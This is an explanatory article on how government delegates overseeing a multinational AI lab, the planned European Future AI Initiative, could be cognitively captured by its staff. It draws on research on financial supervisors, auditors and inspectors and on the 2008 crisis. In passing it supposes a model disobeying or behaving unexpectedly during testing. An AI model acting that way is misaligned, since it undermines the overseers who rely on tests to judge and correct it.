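# Cognitive capture of government delegates to a joint AI lab

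## What cognitive capture is, and who could be captured at a joint AI lab

Cognitive capture is a failure of oversight in which overseers take on the views of the people they oversee and lose the ability to judge them independently. It happens through contact and dependence rather than through payment or threats, and the overseers usually still believe their judgment is independent. Most writing on the subject is about financial regulators, especially those who supervised banks before the 2008 financial crisis, although scholars still dispute how much of the regulators' failure was due to capture.

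The same thing could happen at a joint AI lab, an advanced AI laboratory that several governments fund and oversee together. Each member government sends a delegate to oversee the lab, who may be a civil servant, a diplomat or a scientist on loan from a national institute. The lab's managers, researchers and engineers know far more about the technology than the delegate does, and they supply most of what the delegate hears. The home government learns about the lab largely from its delegate, so if the delegate's judgment becomes skewed, the government's view of the lab does too, even if nobody has lied.

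Suppose the lab has trained a new model and the delegates must decide whether to release it. Staff chose the safety tests, ran them and wrote the summary. A delegate can question the summary, but the most useful question may be about a test nobody ran, and the delegate lacks the knowledge to think of that test. This gap between what staff and delegates know is the expertise asymmetry.

Delegates need to defer to staff on technical facts to oversee the lab well. The danger is that they also start deferring on questions where staff have no special standing, such as how much risk the public should bear or how much harm a three-month delay would do. People who have spent two years building a model will have firm views on both. They will voice those views in the same meetings and the same technical language as the test results, so a delegate may mistake them for facts.

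### Regulatory, cognitive and cultural capture

In the older theory of capture, everyone knows their own interest and pursues it, and belief plays little part. George Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, argued that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry wants favours that only the state can grant, such as subsidies, barriers against new competitors and control over prices. In return, it can provide the votes and money that politicians want. The public has little reason to organise against the bargain because the cost is spread thinly across many people, while the few firms that gain have a strong reason to organise for it. One of Stigler's cases was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, which railways wanted low and farmers with their own trucks wanted high.

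Willem Buiter described how officials can be captured without being bribed. In *Central Banks and Financial Crises* (2008), a paper for the Federal Reserve's annual conference at Jackson Hole, he wrote of officials "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of the group they regulate. He called this cognitive regulatory capture, and his main example was the Federal Reserve, which he thought far too ready to share Wall Street's fears. At a joint AI lab, a delegate who has absorbed the staff's objectives wants what they want for the lab. A delegate who has absorbed their perception of reality may still want exactly what the home government wants, but misjudge how to get it because they now think the risks are as large or as small as the staff do. This second case is harder to detect because the delegate is still loyal to the home government.

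James Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) gives the idea a social basis and calls it cultural capture. An industry gets the same results as in ordinary capture, but by shaping how regulators think, through group identity, status and personal relationships. Buiter's term describes the change in the overseer's thinking, while Kwak's describes the social influences that cause it. The two overlap enough that "cognitive capture" can cover both, as long as it applies only when the overseer's independent judgment suffers. Otherwise it would include every overseer who learned something from the people they oversee.

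Several other failures also produce soft oversight, but they need different remedies. One is bribery, in which an official knowingly accepts money in exchange for leniency, and an investigator can look for the payment. A captured delegate has nothing to hide, so an audit would not reveal the capture.

The revolving door is the movement of people between an overseeing body and the organisations it oversees. An official who hopes for a job at the lab has a reason to go easy on it, and Stigler's theory accounts for that motive. But people who change employers also bring their habits of thought, so a former researcher may arrive as a delegate already seeing the lab as its staff do. The revolving door can therefore contribute to cognitive capture, though either can exist without the other.

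Ignorance and capture need different remedies. A delegate who does not understand a safety test needs someone to explain it. A captured delegate may understand the test very well, but in the terms staff used to explain it, so more briefings from the same people could deepen the capture.

Ideology that the overseer already held is also distinct from capture. A delegate who arrives convinced that labs should publish everything did not get that belief from the staff, and the home government may have picked the delegate because of it. The difference is when the belief formed, so it is worth recording delegates' views before they take up the post. Without that record, the two are very hard to tell apart afterwards.

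A delegate may also adopt the staff's view because the evidence supports it, which is justified persuasion. To an observer, this can look exactly like capture, so agreement with staff is not enough to establish which has occurred. Distinguishing them requires comparing the delegate's view with the views of people outside the lab who judged the same evidence.

### The European Future AI Initiative

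Governments are now setting up such a lab. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the European Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) at a technology summit in Paris. The French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes a non-profit research lab that will practise open science and take on projects too long-term for venture capital and too demanding in computing and engineering for universities.

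The founders put the initial funding at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million over five years. Over the same period, the participating countries plan to add 100 million hours a year on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI models) in public computing centres. That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night, a little under half the number in Jupiter, Germany's largest public AI supercomputer. The lab is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* (2026).

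The plan took shape quickly. In February 2026, the project's funding, location and leadership were still undecided, according to *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026). But the research agenda already included AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and world models, which learn to predict how an environment will behave.

Stigler's kind of capture is possible here, because AMD, for example, sells AI chips and a lab like this needs a great many. But the staff of a non-profit have no profits to protect. They will want money for their projects, freedom to choose them and permission to publish, and most will sincerely think that Europe benefits when they get all of it. A delegate can come to agree with them without any inducement. The delegate's position makes this more likely, because the governments that oversee the lab also founded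 it and want it to succeed. Enthusiasm for the lab is a poor sign of capture, because speaking up for EFAI at home may be part of a delegate's job, whereas a bank supervisor who promoted a bank would be breaking the rules.

The founders intend to create a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal body through which EU countries can carry out a digital project together. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2022/2481* (2022) created this legal form and requires every consortium to have an assembly of members and a director. The assembly has full decision-making power, including over the budget, and appoints the director, who runs the consortium. The Commission takes part in the assembly's discussions without a vote, but it can veto decisions about activities that centrally managed EU programmes help to fund.

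The Decision allows a public body, or a private body with a public-service mission, to represent a member state, so the delegate need not be a ministry official. This flexibility increases the risk of capture. A national research institute or supercomputing centre could send someone able to follow the technical argument, but that person would probably belong to the same profession as the lab's staff and might have former colleagues among them.

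Much else depends on each consortium's statutes. The statutes of the Digital Commons EDIC, for example, let its assembly of members decide whether to wind it up (European Commission, 2025). If EFAI's statutes do the same, the governments' representatives will be able to end EFAI as well as fund it.

EFAI has no adopted statutes because the Commission has not yet approved the consortium, so the rules that matter most for capture are not public. These include who can represent a member state, what technical knowledge the post will require, how long a term will last, and whether representatives will work on the lab's premises. They also include what representatives may tell their governments about confidential research, what say the private partners will have, and whether the assembly must consent before a model is released.

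One known part of EFAI's structure is its advisory committee. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) names Piotr Sankowski, the head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, as a member. Such a committee could give delegates a second opinion on what staff tell them. Its independence would depend on how close the advisers are to the staff, and they may be quite close in a field as small as European frontier AI research.

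### Proposals for other joint labs

EFAI is one version of a broader idea. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues for a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with strengths in AI but without the scale to compete alone with the United States or China. The paper has 29 authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It says little about government control. Member states would oversee the partnership, while its appointed leaders would keep operational autonomy. The paper also calls for fast decisions, because long searches for consensus slowed earlier international projects. It leaves the founding governments to decide whether the partnership licenses its models, runs them centrally and gives members access, releases them openly, or combines these options.

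Delegates have a difficult job under an arrangement of that sort. Where leaders have operational autonomy, most decisions never reach the governments, and the leaders have a large say in which ones do. Delegates therefore need enough independence of mind to ask about matters that aren't on the agenda. They will also find it difficult to check the answers. Abecassis and colleagues point out, in a note on intellectual property, that frontier AI development depends mainly on trade secrets, so an outside expert a delegate consults may not know what the staff know.

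The proposed "CERN for AI" is named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's founding convention gives each member state one vote and up to two delegates on the governing Council. In practice, one delegate represents the government and the other represents the country's scientists. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, is among those who have argued for an AI laboratory on this model. It has also commented on the Franco-German project with the Commission that EFAI grew from, which was then due to start in early 2026. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* recommends including both technical and political people on the board and the committees below it, and moving away from decisions by consensus.

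Following the advice about consensus would affect how much harm capture can do. Under a consensus rule, one delegate who has kept an independent view can block a decision that all the others have come to accept. Majority voting removes that protection, but it also prevents one captured delegate from blocking a restriction that the rest support. Majority voting is therefore safest where delegates form their views separately, and riskiest where they all get their information from the same staff, as they would at a joint lab unless other arrangements were made.

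### Where a captured delegate would matter

The members' representatives and any officials whom governments station at the lab are the most exposed. Experts who advise the delegates can also be captured, as can officials in the capitals if their only regular source of information is a delegate who already shares the staff's outlook. The lab's director belongs to the staff, even though the governments' assembly appoints the director.

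Release is the clearest case because publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is practically irreversible. Once they are published, anyone may have a copy. EFAI's commitment to open science probably creates a presumption in favour of publishing. Delegates will hear the argument for openness from researchers who believe in it and whose reputations grow with what they publish. The argument may be right, but a delegate still has to be able to ask what would count against it for the particular model.

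Delegates can also be captured more slowly, through decisions about safety thresholds. A threshold is a level of dangerous capability, or a test result, at which the lab must stop, add protections or inform its members. Delegates can agree on one calmly while models are far from reaching it. They come under pressure when a model crosses it and staff explain that the test was badly designed or that the result reflects an unrealistic setting. Staff will sometimes be right, since safety tests do have flaws. But a delegate who accepts such an explanation every time is in effect letting staff decide when the threshold applies, even though it was meant to bind them.

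Capture would affect budget decisions by changing what delegates treat as success. The assembly decides how much the lab spends and can influence how the lab divides money and computing time between making models more capable and making them safer. A delegate who has come to measure the lab by its standing against American and Chinese competitors will tend to see safety work as a drain on resources. The same delegate may well lobby the finance ministry at home, with complete conviction, for a larger contribution. Delegates make similar judgments when the assembly appoints a director, decides whether to keep one, or considers closing the project.

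The information that reaches the home government affects all of these, because ministers cannot correct a decision they do not know about. A captured delegate can leave ministers uninformed without meaning to. Suppose a model behaves unexpectedly during a test, and staff treat the episode as routine because they see such things every month. A delegate who has learned to see it as they do will leave it out of the report in good faith, and a minister who would have wanted to ask about it will not know it happened.

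## How overseers come to share the views of the people they oversee

A delegate who in good faith leaves an odd test result out of a report has probably spent months of ordinary work picking up the staff's sense of what is routine. EFAI has not opened yet, so the evidence on how this happens comes from people who oversee banks, company accounts and ships, and from sports referees.

### Identity, status and relationships

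In Kwak's account of cultural capture, regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from someone they see as a member of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone in their social circle. These traits have no bearing on whether the position is right. One person can have all three. Kwak imagines a regulator meeting a bank's lawyer who went to the same law school, earns several times as much, and sends her children to the same school as the regulator's.

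Social identification means counting oneself a member of a group, so that its successes and critics feel like one's own. Very little is needed to trigger it. In experiments that Kwak cites, researchers sorted people into groups at random or by some trivial trait, and the participants then gave more money to members of their own group and punished them less. Swiss officer trainees trusted their own platoon more than other platoons, even though they had been assigned to platoons at random. Kwak also describes how people setting up a new American consumer protection agency visited a large bank in 2010. A bank executive mistook an employee of the bank's existing regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

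A delegate based at the lab could start talking the same way. The delegate might feel stung when a newspaper calls the lab reckless, and a few days later tell the home ministry why "we" had to shorten an evaluation. The shorter evaluation may be sensible, but the ministry wanted an overseer's opinion of it rather than a colleague's.

People belong to several groups at once, and the group most on their mind most influences what they do. A delegate can also identify as a professional overseer, with that profession's standards and loyalties. Kwak thinks few American bank regulators before 2008 had taken the job to protect consumers, so most saw themselves as guardians of an efficient financial system or sided with the bankers. He contrasts them with staff at the Environmental Protection Agency, who often arrive wanting to protect the environment. Delegates to a joint AI lab have no established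 profession of overseers to join.

Status can sway a delegate who feels no kinship with the staff. In one experiment, researchers labelled some players "stars" after a trivia quiz. The label was effectively random, but those players got better offers in a bargaining game. Kwak sees a similar effect in how regulators came to accept value-at-risk models, which estimate statistically how much a bank could lose. The old rules treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. Famous economists supported the new models, and regulators who could not follow the mathematics had to choose between the two approaches. Kwak accepts that an expert's endorsement is some evidence that a theory is correct, but siding with the latest theory also carried prestige.

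At the lab, the equivalent might be a seminar where a respected researcher explains how the new model works and then says that delaying its release would be pointless. The researcher's reputation is a good reason to believe the explanation, but not to believe the claim about delay.

Relationships make it harder to disagree. Kwak quotes a blogger, Steve Randy Waldman, who met US Treasury officials in 2009, came away with more sympathy for them, and concluded that he had "been corrupted, a little". Kwak attended a similar meeting, where the only material benefit was cookies. Repeated contact strengthens the effect. In one study, supermarket cashiers worked faster when a fast colleague could watch them from behind, but only if the two often shared shifts.

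Overseers who do speak up may suffer socially. Irene Mostert studied company directors who supervise top managers and concluded that a critical stance can strain their relations with the managers and lower their status on the board, according to the University of Groningen's *A critical stance may seriously harm a director's social status* (2020). A delegate might face this risk when asking for a second evaluation would make a team miss its deadline, and the team's leader has helped the delegate's family find a flat. The delegate might then let the matter drop and feel considerate, without sensing that their judgment was compromised.

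Pressure can also come from the delegate's own side. The Smith School of Business's *Auditor's Dilemma* reports an experiment in which highly experienced auditors scrutinized aggressive accounting less when they were under pressure from the client or from their own firm. A home government that has staked money and reputation on the lab could similarly weaken its delegate's scrutiny.

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where regulators resemble the industry's people and have many social ties with them. He also expects it to matter more if the industry has high status and a social purpose that regulators can share, and if the issues are so technical that nobody can easily tell who gains from each policy. In an interview with ProMarket, he named technology as a likely case because people see it as the future. He thinks these softer influences matter more where bribery is difficult.

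A joint AI lab fits this description closely. The delegates' own governments chose its purpose, its researchers have high intellectual status, and few people understand the work. Kwak's chapter has a parallel from offshore drilling, where an employee of the American regulator said almost all its inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms.

An organised group on the other side could offset all this. Kwak pointed out to ProMarket that technology companies often face one, as when telecoms firms fought them over rules for internet traffic. It is harder to think of anyone who would come to a joint lab month after month to argue for a slower release.

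Much of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from games with small stakes, and Kwak concedes that capture is very hard to prove in a real agency. The experiments show that such influences exist, but a government cannot use them to predict how far its delegate's views will shift in two years.

### The home crowd

In *Guardians of Finance* (2012), the economists James Barth, Gerard Caprio and Ross Levine compare regulators to referees. The comparison, which Levine explained in an interview with Brown University (2012), came from *Scorecasting*, in which Tobias Moskowitz and Jon Wertheim attribute most of the home advantage in sport to officials who favour the home team. The officials conform to the people around them, without cheating or believing that they are biased. For a financial regulator, those people are from the financial industry. Bankers are in the room when a regulator announces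 a decision they dislike, but taxpayers rarely are.

The evidence that crowds influence referees is mixed. Reade and Singleton (2021) studied football matches in empty stadiums and found that referees gave the visiting team fewer yellow cards, a drop of more than one card every three matches. It was unclear whether this changed match results. Békés and colleagues (2024), in *Favoritism under multiple sources of social pressure*, used the stadium closures of the Covid-19 pandemic and found that crowds had no effect on referees. They point to the host club as another possible source of pressure. If they are right, referees are an even closer comparison for the overseers of a joint lab, because the lab hosts them.

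Bias also depends on the kind of decision. *Judging Under Public Pressure* reports that referees in Germany's top football league favoured the home team in subjective decisions such as yellow cards, but not in decisions where others could clearly identify a mistake. In cricket, Singleton and colleagues compared home umpires with the neutral umpires of an earlier period and concluded that awareness and scrutiny can remove this sort of bias or even reverse it.

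By this reasoning, a delegate is unlikely to miscount failed safety tests, since anyone could check the count. Bias is more likely when the delegate decides that a failed test was unrealistic or that a remaining risk is acceptable. Such judgments are hard to prove wrong, and a delegate makes several in an ordinary week.

### Dependence on the staff for information

A delegate who resists all social pressure still has to work from what staff provide. Kwak cites the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who observed that an agency acting in good faith may depend on information from the firms it regulates and be unable to review it sceptically. Staff can influence delegates in this way without hiding anything, because they choose what to measure, what to call it and which options to present.

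A delegate who sees the same chart every week may come to think of safety as whatever the chart tracks. For example, a chart might track the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. A model that refuses 99% of them still answers 10,000 out of every million, and the percentage doesn't measure how dangerous those answers are. On the chart, though, a rise from 98% to 99% looks like steady progress.

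Delegates can also take on the staff's views by adopting their vocabulary. If staff describe a model's disobedience during a test as an "edge case", a delegate may not think to report it, though they would have phoned the ministry about an "incident". Both words may be defensible, but a delegate who adopts "edge case" also adopts a judgment about how much the event matters.

Control over the options can decide a vote without changing anyone's mind. Suppose seven delegates must choose between open release, restricted access and delay:

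- Three prefer open release, then restricted access, then delay.
- Two prefer restricted access, then delay, then open release.
- Two prefer delay, then open release, then restricted access, which they think would favour a few firms.

Open release beats restricted access by five votes to two, restricted access beats delay by five to two, and delay beats open release by four to three. If the delegates vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the option that enters last always wins. Whoever writes the agenda can therefore pick the result. Delegates will not always divide this way, but staff can also leave an option off the agenda. If they leave out delay, open release wins by five votes to two.

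The amount of contact overseers have with one side also affects their views. Gary Gensler, who then chaired the American derivatives regulator, said in 2011 that probably more than 90% of its 475 meetings over five months had been with large institutions or corporations. Kwak notes that full meeting schedules make it harder for regulators to weigh competing views. A delegate who has twelve meetings in a week, all with the lab's staff, is in much the same position.

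Delegates could protect themselves by admitting when they don't understand an argument, but doing so could hurt their reputations. In *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, Hakenes and Schnabel built a model in which this concern leads to capture even though everyone behaves rationally. Banks look for arguments against tighter regulation. Weak banks, which most need regulating, have more trouble finding them, so an argument that the regulator can follow is a sign of strength. But a sophisticated bank can easily produce an argument that the regulator doesn't understand. Admitting this would damage the regulator's reputation, so the regulator approves the bank anyway. At a joint lab, this might happen when a committee reaches a statistical appendix and nobody asks a question. Each delegate may assume the others are silent because they understand it.

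### Five briefings based on one test

Repetition can mislead a delegate even when every briefing is accurate. Suppose a delegate begins the week thinking there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. Five staff members then each brief the delegate on a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous, so each briefing halves the odds of danger.

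If the five results are independent, the delegate should halve the odds five times, from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 128, or about 0.8%. But if all five briefings rest on one test, the delegate should halve the odds only once, to 1 to 8, or about 11%. A delegate who misses this will estimate the danger at about one-fourteenth of what the evidence supports. If the briefings rest on two independent tests, the probability is about 6%.

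The error is easy to make because the five people may sound independent. One talks about security, another about the model's training, and a third about what users will notice. The delegate has to ask each of them which test the claim rests on. Agreement among delegates also adds little evidence if they all heard about the same test.

Even the one test may deserve less weight than it seems to. Suppose a safe system always passes and a dangerous one passes half the time, so a pass halves the odds that the system is dangerous. If staff ran three independent versions of the test and would have reported a pass on any of them, a dangerous system had a seven in eight chance of passing at least one. A report of a single pass then lowers the delegate's estimate only from 20% to about 18%. The delegate cannot know how much weight to give the pass without finding out how many tests staff ran.

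### A survey of Dutch financial supervisors

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, tried to measure social identification among working overseers. They sent an anonymous survey to all the financial supervisors at the Dutch central bank (De Nederlandsche Bank) and the Dutch financial markets authority, and analysed responses from 254 of them. On average, these respondents had worked in finance for 4.9 years before becoming supervisors and had been supervisors for about six.

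Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Six measured identification with the financial sector, including "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult" and one about saying "we" rather than "they". Four measured professional identity, such as whether being a supervisor was an important part of who they were. Respondents also rated their own job performance as they thought their boss would. Scores averaged 3.2 for identification with finance, 4.5 for professional identity and 6.1 for performance.

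The table gives the main results as standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.18 means that people one standard deviation higher on the first measure were, on average, 0.18 standard deviations higher on the second, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. The last two rows are approximations derived from the published coefficients.

| Link | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Earlier years in finance and identification with finance | 0.18 |
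| Years as a supervisor and identification with finance | 0.14 |
| Identification with finance and performance | −0.17 |
| The same link where professional identity is weak | about −0.37 |
| The same link where professional identity is strong | about −0.03 |

Supervisors who had spent longer in finance identified with it more, and those who identified with it more rated their own performance lower. Identifying with finance went with clearly lower ratings among people with a weak professional identity as supervisors (one standard deviation below average), but this link practically disappeared among those with a strong one. Veltrop and de Haan conclude that agencies should strengthen professional identity, for instance with courses and professional associations, rather than try to cut supervisors off from the industry.

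The paper's text describes the link between identification and performance as negative but gives the coefficient as .18, with no minus sign. The results table gives −0.17, and correlations elsewhere in the paper imply a similar figure, so the link is negative and the missing minus sign is a misprint.

The headline result appears only after adjusting for professional identity. Without any adjustment, the correlation between identification with finance and performance is only −0.05, which is not statistically significant. The adjustment matters because supervisors who identified with finance also tended to identify with their own profession, and people with a strong professional identity rated themselves higher. This overlap fits poorly with the idea that the two identities compete. Some people may identify readily with any group they belong to, although Veltrop and de Haan tried to allow for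 this.

The performance measure is the weakest part of the study. It covers whether supervisors complete their duties, not whether they are lenient, so a captured supervisor could sincerely give themselves full marks. The ratings correlated only weakly (0.17) with the formal evaluations that respondents reported. Veltrop and de Haan, who both worked at the central bank, could not check the ratings against outside assessments because the survey was anonymous.

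The survey also cannot establish cause, because it took place at one point in time. For example, someone who is struggling as a supervisor may begin to feel closer to their former industry. The survey did not follow anyone through the job, so it is better evidence of whom an agency hires than of how a delegate changes in post. The coefficient of 0.14 for years as a supervisor would fit a slow drift towards the industry, but Veltrop and de Haan write that they found no such link. Even if the link exists, the coefficient compares different people, and the supervisors most critical of the industry may have left early.

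### Later tests of the same idea

Veltrop and colleagues later returned to two Dutch supervisory agencies with an experiment as well as a survey, and found that identifying with the financial sector led supervisors to be lenient. Having worked in finance contributed to leniency through this identification, but less so among supervisors with a strong professional identity. This fills the biggest gap in the 2014 study, which used a general rating of job performance, because leniency is a much closer measure of capture.

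Park, Lee and Hahl's *Mitigating ingroup bias in regulatory firms* (2025) used inspection records to track 86 inspectors at a private company through 24,650 inspections of 462 ships, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Why Do Regulatory Firms Sometimes Underperform?* The inspectors were less rigorous with clients from their own country than with foreign ones, but the more professional inspectors treated both alike. After a major maritime accident, the bias reversed and inspectors became disproportionately strict with domestic clients. The less professional inspectors also drove this reversal.

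The inspectors showed this bias without any financial motive or earlier relationship with a client. Delegates may likewise go easier on staff who share their nationality, or on a lab they see as European and competing with American and Chinese ones. Given the reversal, a delegate who becomes harsh after a scandal may be no more independent than before. However, the study covers only one company and treats longer inspections as stricter, which may not always be true.

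Overseers can also be biased toward their former employers. Accountants at the US Securities and Exchange Commission were less likely to spot an error in a company's accounts if their own former firm had audited that company, as the McCombs School of Business reported in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* The bias faded as they gained experience as regulators. Loyalty to an old firm could fade while sympathy for the industry as a whole grows, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the Dutch figure for years in the job.

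Identification can also form quickly. In experiments with auditors who had no history with the client, Bauer (2015), in *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience*, found that those who identified more with the client because they shared its values agreed more with its preferred accounting treatment. The effect went away when they were reminded of their professional identity. A new delegate who shares the lab's values could therefore lean towards the staff in the first week.

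In Bauer's earlier thesis, *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, auditors with a stronger professional identity did not agree less with the client, even after a reminder of that identity. Their agreement depended on whether the identity was on their minds when they made the judgment. If that holds for delegates, a course at the start of the job may do little unless something also reminds them of their role just before a decision. Researchers at Newcastle University have registered a trial, *Ingroup Bias in Regulatory Enforcement and Implications for Food Integrity*, planned for August to December 2026. It will test whether people who monitor food standards go easier on firms from their own group, and whether a reminder to be impartial helps.

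A delegate's professional identity may even make capture more likely. Sah (2022) argues in *The Professionalism Paradox* that people often consider themselves highly professional but have only a shallow idea of what professionalism involves, which can make them more vulnerable to conflicts of interest. Workplaces that rely on professional values at the expense of monitoring may therefore fail to prevent such conflicts. For example, delegates who are sure of their own professionalism may see no reason to ask where their briefings came from.

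## What the financial crisis of 2008 shows about captured regulators

The studies of supervisors, auditors and ship inspectors measured fairly small shifts in judgment. The claim that adopting an industry's views can disable a whole regulator rests mostly on the financial crisis of 2008. In the years before the crisis, American lenders gave mortgages to people with poor credit (subprime mortgages), and banks bundled these loans into securities and sold them around the world. House prices peaked in 2006 and then fell, borrowers defaulted, and in September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt.

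The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, was well placed to notice the danger. One of its main duties was to keep the financial system stable, and it had about 2,500 supervisory staff and 500 economists, as Golub, Kaya and Reay note in *What Were They Thinking* (2015). Yet its officials did little while the risks grew, which some critics blame on cognitive capture.

### Buiter's charge and the replies

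Buiter put this accusation to Fed officials in person at the Jackson Hole conference in August 2008. His paper compared the Fed with the European Central Bank and the Bank of England over the previous year, and ranked the Fed last at steering the economy and at preventing the next crisis. Of the three, only the Fed also supervised banks, which Buiter thought had exposed it to capture. He called its interest-rate cuts "excessively aggressive", according to Central Banking's *Ex-BoE's Buiter attacks Fed at Jackson Hole*. He also objected that the Fed lent against hard-to-value assets on terms open to abuse, and banks that expect such help have less reason to be careful.

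Willem Buiter told the 2008 Jackson Hole conference that "the Fed listens to Wall Street and believes what it hears". Naked Capitalism's *Buiter Provokes Wrath at Jackson Hole* (2008) reproduces the line from Bloomberg, along with the replies. Frederic Mishkin, a Fed governor, said Buiter's paper fired "a lot of unguided missiles" and that research supported rapid rate cuts. Stanley Fischer of Israel's central bank held up a fire extinguisher. Alan Blinder, a former Fed vice chairman, thought the Fed had done a "pretty good" job given the size of the crisis. In the revised paper, Buiter thanked Blinder for showing that a speaker can be "both extremely funny and quite wrong on the substance".

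The reported replies defended the Fed's decisions but did not address whether the Fed heard too much from one industry. The quality of the decisions does matter, though. Even Naked Capitalism, which sided with Buiter, accepted that the Fed might be too close to Wall Street and still have made the right decisions.

Buiter listed among the Fed's errors that it overestimated how much the wider economy would suffer as banks cut back their borrowing and lending. His revised paper is dated 14 September 2008. Lehman filed for bankruptcy the next day, and the worst economic crisis since the 1930s followed. The bankers' fears for the wider economy were closer to the truth than Buiter's estimate, so officials who shared them may have been right to. His worry about encouraging reckless lending could still be sound. But his charge mainly concerns how the Fed reacted once the crisis had begun, and it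 does little to explain why supervisors had missed the danger beforehand.

### Beim's review of the New York Fed

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, hired David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it supervised banks. Beim's team interviewed people who did the work, and he later said that there had been no restrictions. According to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014), a reprint of an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, his 27-page report found that managers decided by consensus and put findings through layers of vetting that watered them down. It also found that examiners feared making a mistake or contradicting a superior, and that some gatekeepers used their authority to protect the banks they supervised.

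Several people told the team that supervisors deferred too much to banks, which made them less forceful in looking for problems and following up on them. Examiners who worked inside the banks relied on good relations with bankers and often thought avoiding confrontation helped them do their job, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*.

In a footnote, Beim quoted one supervisor as saying, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked him to remove the quote, and he refused. He recalled in PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) that they gave no argument and seemed embarrassed.

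The report was confidential until 2010, according to Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's 'intensely deferential' regulatory culture*. ProPublica brought it back into the news in September 2014 with a story about secret recordings by a former examiner, Carmen Segarra. That November, Beim testified at a Senate hearing on the New York Fed's supervision. The opening statement in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-570* refers to troubling reports that the bank had gone back to business as usual. Beim remained critical too. According to Central Banking, he called the New York Fed "surprisingly bland" in enforcing its rules against big banks and said that employees who spoke out often got "hammered down".

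Beim's report is strong evidence of soft supervision, but much of it describes people who saw problems and did not press them. An examiner who is afraid to contradict a superior still has the independent opinion that a captured examiner has lost. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) reports that some interviewees also blamed the deference on supervisors' lack of seniority, training, experience and confidence. The gatekeepers and the footnote fit the idea of capture better, although the footnote is one person's impression of their colleagues.

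### The IMF and the governments it reviewed

The case most like a joint AI lab is surveillance by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), in which its staff regularly review member countries' economies and warn of risks. Neither the staff nor the officials they review, who work in finance ministries, central banks and regulators, had profits to protect. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which is independent of IMF management, examined surveillance in 2004–07. It concluded that IMF staff had largely endorsed what American and British officials believed about their own financial systems.

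The evaluators read internal and published documents and covered 39 countries and the European Union. They interviewed IMF staff, board members, national officials and people at banks and other international bodies. They checked these sources against each other and discarded unusual views unless they found further support for them. This rule is a slight weakness in a study of groupthink, because it may exclude dissenting views. They asked whether the IMF had noticed the risks as they grew and told its members, and did not blame it for failing to predict the crisis.

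The IMF mostly missed the warning signs before the crisis. In 2007 its staff wrote that America's main banks were sound and that systemic risks appeared low. They published their first analysis of subprime lending that July, more than six months after the trouble had surfaced. They also encouraged Germany and Canada to seek the innovation and profits of American and British banks. Some of the "impediments" they wanted to remove later helped to protect countries like these.

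Iceland's banks grew from about 100% of the country's annual output in 2003 to almost 1,000%. In their 2007 review, IMF staff still called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable". A member of the IMF's Executive Board objected that Iceland was behaving like a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. After the review, Iceland went about six months without an IMF mission chief.

Even the IMF's own chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, had warned in 2005 that new financial products could make a crisis worse and that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks. Nobody followed this up in the IMF's work programme or its main reports. Most of those who explained this to the evaluators said colleagues had thought such a crisis unlikely. Others thought colleagues resented Rajan for taking the lead on financial matters.

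The evaluators used "groupthink" to mean the tendency of a close, similar group to consider questions only within one way of thinking and never challenge its basic premises. Most IMF staff were macroeconomists who believed that markets would discipline banks and that advanced economies were unlikely to have a crisis. "Intellectual capture" referred to the staff's relations with national officials, who had better data and large teams of well-qualified economists. IMF staff were uncomfortable challenging these officials and sometimes in awe of them. The chapter that explains this calls it "perhaps a case of intellectual capture", but the foreword and the office's newsletter, *Evaluation of Run-Up to Crisis* (2011), both list intellectual capture as a cause without the "perhaps".

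The best evidence for capture is how differently IMF staff treated similar countries. One unit covered both Ireland and the United Kingdom, and it raised risks with Ireland that it did not discuss with the British, a difference that lack of skill cannot explain. The IMF also regularly checked which emerging markets were in danger of a crisis, but it left out advanced economies. Senior staff and board members suggested adding them as early as 2003–04. Some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments that they were on the list. When staff finally built a version for advanced economies in 2009 and fed it data from 2006, it rated the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland as high-risk. They had designed it with hindsight, so this result overstates how well it would have worked before the crisis.

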